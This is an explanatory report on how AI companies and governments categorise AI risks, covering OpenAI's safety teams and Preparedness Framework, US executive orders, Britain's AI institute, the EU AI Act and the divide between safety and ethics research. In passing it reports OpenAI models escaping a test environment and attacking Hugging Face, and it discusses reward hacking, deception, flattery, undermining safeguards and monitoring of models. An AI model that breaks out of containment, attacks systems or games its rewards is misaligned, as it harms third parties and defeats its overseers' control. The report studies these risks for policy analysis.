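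These teams replaced a trust and safety division whose head had left in July, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, told a US Senate forum that OpenAI wanted to consider risks "from the more near-term risks to the longer-term ones". He said work on bias, misuse and made-up facts was going on outside Preparedness.

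The division was only partly by date. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and it gave Superalignment four years to solve the problem. It chose superintelligence as the target to aim at a higher level of capability rather than a later year. The team also expected to study many of the problems on existing models. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, OpenAI makes Safety Systems responsible for future human-level AI as well as current models. All three teams therefore had reason to work on a shared cause such as reward hacking.

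### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. The promise was for work on the problem in general rather than for the new team OpenAI had formed to work on it. OpenAI called that team its main research bet but expected other teams to contribute.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the most dangerous kind of AI, but Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews.

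One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with most of the rest in the fourth year. The team lasted only about ten of the pledge's 48 months. On an even schedule, it would have received a little over 4% of the June 2023 total by then, so receiving far less than 20% doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind schedule. The refusals are better evidence that the pledge had little influence on who got chips.

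In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the team with Jan Leike, was leaving. Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company.

### Whether a distant goal made the team easier to cut

The best evidence that the time horizon mattered comes from OpenAI's leaders. After Leike criticised the company in public, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out their approach to safety, which Kahn says emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Superalignment's main results were also meant for models that did not yet exist, so OpenAI could refuse it chips without delaying a product.

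Office politics is another possible explanation for the team's chip shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman. Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and five of Kahn's sources said its access got worse afterward. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the boardroom dispute can't fully explain it.

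Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe* quotes his list of subjects that deserved much more effort, which included security, monitoring and effects on society as well as superalignment. If OpenAI was neglecting all of them, it was not cutting work simply because the benefits were far away.

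OpenAI's other reorganisations allow a rough comparison between teams working on distant and immediate problems. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI and his AGI readiness* records the end of a second team with a distant focus, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* covers a third, a group of seven that promoted the company's mission of making such AI benefit everyone. The trust and safety division, which dealt with the most immediate problems, had disappeared before any of these teams. Preparedness was also unstable, and the newsletter Obsolete reported that its second head had left the post to become an intern on a healthcare team.

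Teams with distant aims did worst, but no time horizon protected a team, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of time horizon from other causes. I think competition for chips created the pressure, and a separate team with a distant goal and one powerful sponsor was badly placed to resist it. The distant goal may also be why OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of its computing power, since I doubt it would have publicly promised that much to routine work on ChatGPT. If the researchers had been scattered across other teams, outsiders might never have heard about the refusals.

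### Where the work sits in 2026

Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He listed an alignment team alongside Safety Systems and Preparedness, and said other teams had taken over some of Superalignment's research.

OpenAI changed its structure again in summer 2026 and now divides its work on catastrophic risks by subject. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

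In favor of the change, TNW fairly argues that specialists who sit with the engineers can act on a warning, while a central team may only file it. But perhaps nobody then examines what the subjects have in common. One jailbreak could help both a hacker and someone seeking a biological weapon, and the leaders responsible for those two subjects might each treat it as a small part of their own problem.

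Safety work on the newest models has meanwhile received resources that Superalignment could not get. OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Early results also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

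That figure and the 2023 pledge are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared directly. But OpenAI accepted this overhead within weeks, once the danger had reached its own research systems. It also began using its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, partly to reduce reward hacking and deception. This work is close to what Superalignment was created to study, now applied to models in training.

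### Sorting by what goes wrong

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme without dates in 2025. They divided the risks of human-level AI into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a person uses the AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** many people and systems interact to cause harm, and no single one is at fault.

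Fraud and a biological attack both count as misuse, so one team could look for safeguards that work against both. The invented murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police would probably count as a mistake, and lasting inequality from biased systems as a structural risk. The researchers concentrated on misuse and misalignment because they expected ordinary engineering to prevent most mistakes and thought structural risks often needed new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. Slow social harms therefore received little of the work, even though the scheme included them.

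In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI groups risks by type of failure and notes that each type includes both present and speculative risks.

### How a category becomes a test

Frontier safety frameworks sort risks by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several companies' frameworks. The elements it identifies include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and a commitment to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under that version, a model that reaches a given level of dangerous capability needs a matching level of protection. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

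OpenAI's rules show the steps in most detail. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, names three "tracked" categories, each with a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. The table gives a simplified version of the High thresholds.

| Tracked category | A model reaches High if it can | What OpenAI must then have |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release |
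| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security |

OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. If the results are unclear, they can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts. A group of senior staff then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The company also publishes its findings with each major model, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Naming a risk category therefore creates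 jobs, tests and a possible reason to delay a release.

OpenAI applied this process to Astra. On 7 August 2026 it decided that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

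OpenAI's Critical threshold gave a warning, but the company had not prepared its response. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later, Astra had probably reached it, and OpenAI was still promising the update.

How a framework defines its categories can also determine whether a safeguard applies. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked model autonomy as a single category. In 2025 the company kept tracking self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds.

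In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts accused the company of leaving out the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's framework mentions that combination in its description of the risk, but not in its list of required safeguards. There is no threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders have no agreed way to settle the dispute, which returned in July.

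*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would need only strong security at the High level, although a misaligned model doing that work might affect every later model.

### What falls below the threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

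The last of these criteria tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, even though none of them is a date. If AI-enabled fraud cost people $20 billion a year for 15 years, the $300 billion total would be in the range OpenAI calls severe. But the fraud would probably not qualify, because the losses accumulate gradually and banks could act in the meantime. Most of the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes would be excluded for the same reason.

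OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its original risk categories, in 2025. It thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now relies on usage rules and on investigating influence campaigns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. The subject has partly returned for legal reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

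Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, find that other companies' frameworks converge on similar risks: weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most have no threshold that would require action if, say, a model systematically disadvantaged Black people applying for housing or jobs. The two exceptions they name are the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and the AI developer Cohere, whose framework includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

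Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests then influence which research people can fund and publish. Existing research may also influence the frameworks, since a company writing one will find it easier to include risks that researchers already know how to measure.

The companies reply that thresholds suit rare, severe harms and that they handle ordinary harms elsewhere. OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Google DeepMind gives a similar reason. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes some of these separate measures. The company bans scams and the promotion of self-harm, scans for child abuse material, and sends conversations that show acute distress to a model that reasons before it answers.

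There is a good technical argument for this separation. Testers assessing weapons risks need to find the most a model can do for a determined attacker, because one success could be catastrophic. To assess discrimination, they need to measure what the model usually does across thousands of ordinary decisions, and the results may differ between a hospital and a bank. A company might also never release a model if it stopped development whenever one showed any bias.

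A threshold can trigger a review rather than stop development, as NVIDIA's does. Other companies could set a similar threshold for a measured gap between racial groups. Their current policies on ordinary harms may be good, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't easily tell when a company has failed to act.

Separate policies can also miss a shared cause. OpenAI's current framework is dated 15 April 2025, and ten days later the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, without having tested it for flattery. Flattery falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, but the experiment by Denison and colleagues had already linked it to reward tampering, a more serious fault. The framework covers something close to reward tampering under "undermining safeguards", another of its research subjects. OpenAI could test each new model for both faults and check whether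 the models that flatter most are also the most likely to undermine their safeguards.

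## How governments sort risks, and what followed

A government's risk categories can steer public research money and determine which products legally need a safety check, whereas a company's apply only to its own models. The United States' record is particularly useful because its government considered long-term AI risk in 2016 and explained why it was setting the subject aside.

### The same policies either way

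The US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

One reason was that the council, like experts in private companies, thought AI as capable as a person at every mental task was at least decades away. The White House officials who signed the covering letter thought it very unlikely within 20 years.

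The council's other reason depended less on timing. It thought the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best way to build capacity for the speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems people could already see, while funding research on more advanced systems and how to manage them. This shared-cause argument assumes that policies against early harms would work almost as well against later ones. If that is right, officials lose little by ignoring whether a risk is labelled long-term.

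The council supported the argument by saying that fairness and safety are related technical problems. In both, developers try to avoid unintended behaviour and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. One of its examples was a photo-captioning program that gave a racist label to some close-ups of dark-skinned people, although tests had found it accurate on most photos. Another was the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which might cover up a mess instead of removing it. More thorough testing would help with both.

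Other fairness problems transfer less well. The council also described a program that learns to spot false names by looking for unusual first names. It would wrongly flag many members of a small ethnic group because few people in the data share their names. Collecting more of those names would reduce the error but would not stop a robot from hiding messes.

Another weakness of the claim about building capacity is that capacity tends to stay in the agency that built it. The first American rules of this period covered drones and cars. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule on small drones took effect in August 2016, and the Department of Transportation published a policy on automated vehicles the next month. The council noticed that airlines shared data on safety incidents while carmakers had no comparable system, and it recommended more sharing. In 2021 the road safety regulator started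 requiring reports of crashes involving automated driving. But nobody extended the practice to general AI models, whose American developers had no similar duty until state laws began to impose one in 2026.

The council did not rely entirely on its forecast. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than 10 years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, and it told officials to watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. Researchers suggested several milestones, including a system that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By early 2023, ChatGPT could translate between all these languages and write the poem. Watching for milestones is a sensible response to uncertain dates, but the recommendations only required officials to report a milestone when it arrived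 and did not say what anyone should do next.

President Obama took a similar view in an interview that autumn. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes him as expecting that people would see general AI coming over three to five decades, if it came at all, and that a later generation would "figure it out". MIRI, a research institute concerned with the long-term risks, still called the council's report very promising because it acknowledged those risks and recommended research on them.

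### What the research plan paid for

The council released *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) alongside its report. One of the plan's seven strategies covered safety and security, and it listed "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" with explaining AI decisions, verifying systems and defending them against attack. The long-term part is one paragraph about systems that might rewrite their own software. It calls for ways to check that such systems still follow their designers' goals, to confine them during testing and to let them work out what users want. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had proposed the last of these to the White House as one of four topics.

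The plan sorted safety research partly by time horizon but kept both kinds under one heading, which should have made cross-cutting work easier to fund. It is hard to establish whether it did, because the plan provided no funding. It set objectives and left each agency to pursue its own priorities within its own budget.

The spending records are not much help. The government put $1.1 billion into unclassified research on AI-related technologies in 2015, but that total covers all AI research. It first collected AI spending figures from individual agencies for the 2020 fiscal year, when it requested $973.5 million for non-defence agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). A table in the council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) lists 21 agencies, 11 of which were doing some work on safety and security and 18 of which were making long-term investments in research. The table doesn't show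 the size of each agency's projects or separate long-term safety from ordinary security.

The term "long-term" can mislead readers of these documents. In the plan's first strategy, it describes research that may take 5, 10 or more years to produce results, including research towards general-purpose AI. Someone who searched the federal plans for long-term AI work would mostly find funding for making AI more capable. The government therefore treated the remoteness of general AI both as a reason not to make policy about its risks and as a reason to fund its development, since companies were unlikely to wait decades for a return.

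The strategy headings changed little. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists eight strategies. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* added a ninth and kept text from 2016. Safety and security remained the fourth strategy under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, while rules for AI developers were far less stable.

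### One capability and a 30-day window

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded that order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

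The order sorts models by how good they are at cyber operations. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of this ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

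The order provides no new research money. It tells the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds for AI tools that detect software flaws. Most of its practical measures strengthen ordinary defences:

- new security directives for civilian federal agencies;
- a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes;
- easier access to security tools for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

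Like other basic security work, these measures apply across categories of risk. They are close to what the council advised in 2016, although the White House order doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence.

The gaps in the order come from its focus on hacking ability, not from any time horizon. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or one that resisted correction, unless the model was also good at hacking. Its instruction to federal prosecutors is just as narrow, covering only people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during a break-in. A fraudster who phones someone and asks for money in a relative's cloned voice is still breaking the law, but the order does not make that crime a priority.

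The measures that followed were less voluntary than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The model received approval for a broad launch on about 8 July. This chronology comes mainly from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which adds that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded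 that the government was in effect licensing models.

Politics explains the form of this policy better than any taxonomy does. In late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), and the risk hardly changed in the days before Trump signed this one. The main difference in the signed version was a review period of 30 days instead of 90, according to the commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Its author saw the signing as a victory for officials worried about safety over those who wanted faster development.

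The treatment of the two companies is more ambiguous. The administration and Anthropic had been arguing for months over limits on the military use of Claude. A writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials wanted to hurt the company and were not very afraid of its model. The Center for American Progress shares this distrust but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic before launching GPT-5.6, so the administration may have treated it more gently simply because it was willing to cooperate.

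Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider pattern of government by executive discretion, and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules. The published categories matter less under such a policy, because officials can act on a model whether or not it fits one. Capability still mattered at the start, as an administration opposed to regulating AI began reviewing models soon after one proved very good at hacking.

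### Bletchley and the British institute

The British government started with the risks that Washington had set aside in 2016. In November 2023 it held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Of the four roundtables about risks, three covered subjects tied to existential risk, namely misuse for purposes such as biological or cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, from elections and crime to bias and global inequality.

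The organisers explained this choice in an introduction they published before the summit. They thought that existing international processes and each country's own institutions were better places to deal with misinformation, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation, and said they did not wish to minimise these harms. Their argument was about who should handle present harms, and it doesn't imply that those harms matter less. But more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, also objected in a speech in London on the summit's first day, arguing that the harm is already existential for an elderly patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

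The organisers' argument works only if the other institutions have enough money and authority. In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. In February 2024 it offered £10 million to help existing regulators, which handled matters such as discrimination and privacy, build AI expertise. The ten-to-one ratio overstates the difference in total spending, because regulators could also use their ordinary budgets, but it is a better guide to where ministers put new money.

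Neither group of risks got a new AI law before the other. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers and was not a regulator. The regulators had to apply laws, most of which Parliament had written before chatbots existed. No single body was responsible for AI, and a complaint about a biased hiring program could fall under equality law, data protection law or both.

The institute's grants were broader than the summit's agenda. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic safety", or how society can better withstand the effects of AI. Eligible subjects included deepfakes and misinformation, which the summit had left to others.

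In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Time horizon can't explain this decision, since bias and fraud are both present harms and only fraud got a team. The government instead sorted harms by whether they counted as a matter of security or crime.

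The institute continued to support long-term research after changing its name. That July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The institute's own staff also do cross-cutting work, such as the reward hacking study by Golechha and colleagues.

The timing suggests that politics influenced the new name. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where US vice-president JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. Bias and free speech were by then partisan subjects in Washington, and in June 2025 the US government also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. British ministers said they were concentrating on national security and crime, which may well be true but doesn't explain why they mentioned free speech.

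### A common list of risks

The Bletchley summit also commissioned the work that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report brings together evidence for governments but makes no policy recommendations. It comes with no grants or regulatory powers, so any influence depends on other people adopting its categories and evidence.

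The Center for American Progress, for example, uses the three categories to explain the purpose of a frontier AI law to American readers. But its examples of malfunctions are loss of control and misalignment, and it leaves out the everyday errors of AI agents. A reader who learned the categories only from the think tank could easily think malfunctions are a long-term problem, even though the original category doesn't specify a time horizon.

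The word "systemic" can cause worse confusion. In the international report by Bengio and colleagues, systemic risks come from the spread of AI across society, as when many people lose their jobs. In European Union law, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, while EU law classes it as a systemic risk. Two governments could each report spending on systemic risks when the money went to entirely different research.

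Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy, environmental harm and copyright to other bodies, using the same logic as the Bletchley agenda. This keeps a long report manageable, but an official who relies on it as a complete list will miss several of the harms people are most likely to complain about this year.

### Europe's rules for uses and for models

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most of the rest alone. The proposal sorted risks by what a system was for, without reference to when the harm might occur.

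That approach didn't suit general-purpose models, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or look for flaws in software. Governments and members of the European Parliament added rules for these models during the negotiations, and the subject became much more urgent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise of December 2023 put basic duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model may belong in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models in that group must test them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

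The EU had planned to phase the rules in over several years. In July 2026 it changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

| Rules | Example | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Government "social scoring" of citizens | February 2025 | Already in force, with a ban on "nudification" apps added from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Testing the most powerful models | August 2025 | Already in force |
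| High-risk uses | Screening job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | A safety component in a toy | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The new dates and the added ban appear in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

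The rules are taking effect in almost the reverse of the order a near-term label would suggest, and this didn't require anyone to sort the risks by date. Biased hiring software is a present harm, and the Commission had planned to regulate it from the start. Negotiators added the duties on general-purpose models late, and those duties cover risks as speculative as loss of control. Yet the duties on hiring software will begin more than two years after the duties on general-purpose models.

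The delay was partly practical. Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk requirements by following technical standards, and the standards bodies were late. Politics probably explains much of the rest. European leaders had become anxious about falling behind the United States and China, and industry groups campaigned for a pause. The high-risk rules also affect many more businesses than the rules for the most powerful models, so they had more potential opponents. The EU could still act quickly on a present harm when the victims were easy to identify and few people would defend the product, as it did when it banned apps that make fake nude images.

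A code of practice, published in July 2025, shows providers of the most powerful models how to meet their duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Companies also have to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft, from November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list. Under the final code, a company must consider discrimination but has to assess it in full only if the company judges the risk to be systemic. The four subjects still on the main list closely resemble those in companies' own frontier safety frameworks, which suggests that drafters preferred risks for which tests already existed.

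These choices leave a gap for someone whose job application is rejected by biased software built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer may have decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, and the company selling the hiring software will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The applicant can still use European anti-discrimination and data protection laws, but those mostly help after the damage is done, and the applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The division of responsibility could matter even after 2027, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most of their uses. If one model produces the same bias in hiring tools across ten countries, each country's authority could find a faulty product before anyone examines the model.

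Germany may soon create a similar division inside a single institute. According to the research organisation LawAI, the core of Germany's planned AI safety institute will be the federal cybersecurity office, responsible for "security", and the federal network regulator, responsible for "safety". The institute's exact scope is still unsettled. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was both a cyberattack and a failure to keep AI under control, so under this plan either agency could reasonably have taken the case or left it to the other.

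## Whether the two kinds of work ignore each other or compete

Companies and governments have mostly assigned work on present harms and work on catastrophic ones to different people. That could be a sensible division of labour, but many critics think the two compete, with talk of human extinction taking attention and money away from people whom AI already harms.

### The charge and the opposite claim

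In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that existential risk takes up so much of the money for alignment that researchers can neglect immediate dangers such as emotional manipulation. They pointed to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research.

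The charge of distraction returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a public warning. The post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for slower development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". In November, Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick's worry that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from problems such as AI's effect on jobs. Mollick thinks people should worry about catastrophe too, so the complaint is about how much attention each problem gets.

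Lennard's argument is partly about motive, which is separate from effect. Executives might try to distract the public and fail, or distract it unintentionally.

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite claim, that the risk of it outweighs everything else. Silva and Oduro quote two examples from 2023. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said the prospect of AI replacing us was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

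This view often rests on a calculation. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If a funder counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the project saves 8,000 lives on average, and a project on present harms that saved 10,000 would be better. If the funder also counts 100 trillion people who might live later, the first project saves 100 million lives on average, and hardly any project on present harms could save as many.

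Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that benefits elsewhere can't make up for violating someone's rights. They also suspect that the method leaves out slow routes to disaster, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They think early and late work could inform each other in theory, but not while one side uses a method under which it always wins. That side doesn't always win, as the figure of 8,000 lives illustrates, but it usually does once someone counts trillions of future people.

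The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how big the risks are and how to compare them. Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other is a factual question, but people on both sides have often answered it without checking the evidence.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the charge into steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

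- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

Critics charge that these effects distract people from present harms. To support this, they would have to show that each effect happened, that talk of extinction caused it, and that present harms received less attention as a result.

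Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the launch of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment might also pay for work on present problems. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group isn't neutral. Their point about causes is still good, though it leaves the charge unproven rather than refuted.

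### How separate the communities are

Three pairs of researchers have used published papers to measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, and each pair chose and sorted its papers differently. The pairs are Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*), and Silva and Oduro.

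| Researchers | Papers | How they separated safety from ethics | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555, up to July 2025 | By source: two ethics conferences on one side, a collection of safety research on the other | 95.4% of papers do not engage with the other field |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | By the keywords in each paper, after a language model had removed irrelevant ones | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community |
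| Silva and Oduro | 69,290, from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model applied written definitions to each title and abstract | Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it treats the two fields' concerns as connected. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. That left 163 papers:

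- 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions.
- 59 did both, which the pair call critical bridging.
- 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject it.

Open conflict is much rarer in research papers than in the press. Most of it comes from ethics researchers, who wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. Far more often, papers don't mention the other field at all, as was true of 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers.

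A paper on detecting faulty code has little reason to discuss theories of justice, so the 95.4% figure is less damning than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparable figure for any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it's hard to know how unusual this one is. They checked 272 of the model's classifications themselves, but they agreed with it only moderately until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement isn't fully independent. Still, errors would have to be very common to change the result much. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the disengaged papers, the share would still be above 93%.

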